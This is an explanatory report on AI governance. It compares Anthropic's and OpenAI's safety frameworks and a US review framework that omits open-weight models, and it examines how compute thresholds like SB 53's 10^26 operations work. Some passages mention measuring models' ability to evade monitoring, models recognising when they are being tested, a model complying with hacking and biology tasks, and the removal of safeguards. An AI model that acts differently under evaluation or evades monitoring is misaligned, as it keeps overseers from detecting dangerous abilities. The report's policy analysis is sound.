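Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including AI's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they may make it harder for developers to agree on what counts as crossing a limit. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes Anthropic's plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, verify its safety practices and report incidents. These evaluators would provide the independent check that OpenAI's proposal lacks, at least at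 companies that let them in.

### What the US framework and company policies leave out

Under a voluntary White House framework, the government reviews certain closed models for their hacking ability, but the framework doesn't cover open-source models so far, according to The Next Web. Claude models that refuse dangerous requests could therefore face a government review, while GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, would not. The review adds to the burden on developers that already have more safeguards.

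The US government can still test open-weight models without a review under this framework, as its Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Testing after publication can warn defenders, but it can't lead to a safer release, because nobody can recall the weights. To make a release safer, the government would need access to the model before its weights are published, and a foreign developer has little reason to volunteer that. Adding open models to the framework might therefore influence American developers more than Chinese ones.

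Laws don't necessarily make the voluntary policies binding either. Anthropic handles legal requirements that differ from its policy, including those of SB 53, in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the law, while its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. Both companies therefore seem free to withdraw promises that exceed legal requirements without breaking the law.

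### What a computing threshold can catch

SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. Some of the models below the threshold were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

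backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic said "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, SB 53 still covers Anthropic's strongest models. It would not cover a rival that reached similar ability with less computing power.

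With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model that has 100 billion parameters and trains on 50 trillion tokens takes

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^{13}) = 3 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. That is less than a third of the threshold in SB 53, but three times the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic has proposed a training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wants this lower figure because, he says, relying only on 10²⁶ left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The change might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, since it believes it trains its models more efficiently. The proposal is therefore some evidence that the company will accept burdens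 when the law imposes them on others too.

Lowering the threshold makes up for more efficient training methods only temporarily. If those methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold offsets about two years of progress. It also brings smaller training runs under the rule. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations lowers the minimum cost of a covered run from $100 million to $10 million. Restricting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, spares small ones the paperwork but also exempts a small company with an unusually efficient method.

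Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on leading models mostly assume that ability comes from ever larger pretraining, just as developers were turning to other methods. Models can also improve by using more computing power on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. A threshold of this size also misses someone who uses little computing power to remove a finished model's safeguards, as does the EU's one-third rule for modifiers.

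Regulators could instead test what models can do, and McCandlish argues that they should consider actual ability as well as training size. But a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before training begins, whereas testers need a model to test. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed. A low computing threshold would be better for deciding which developers must run such tests than for judging which models are dangerous.
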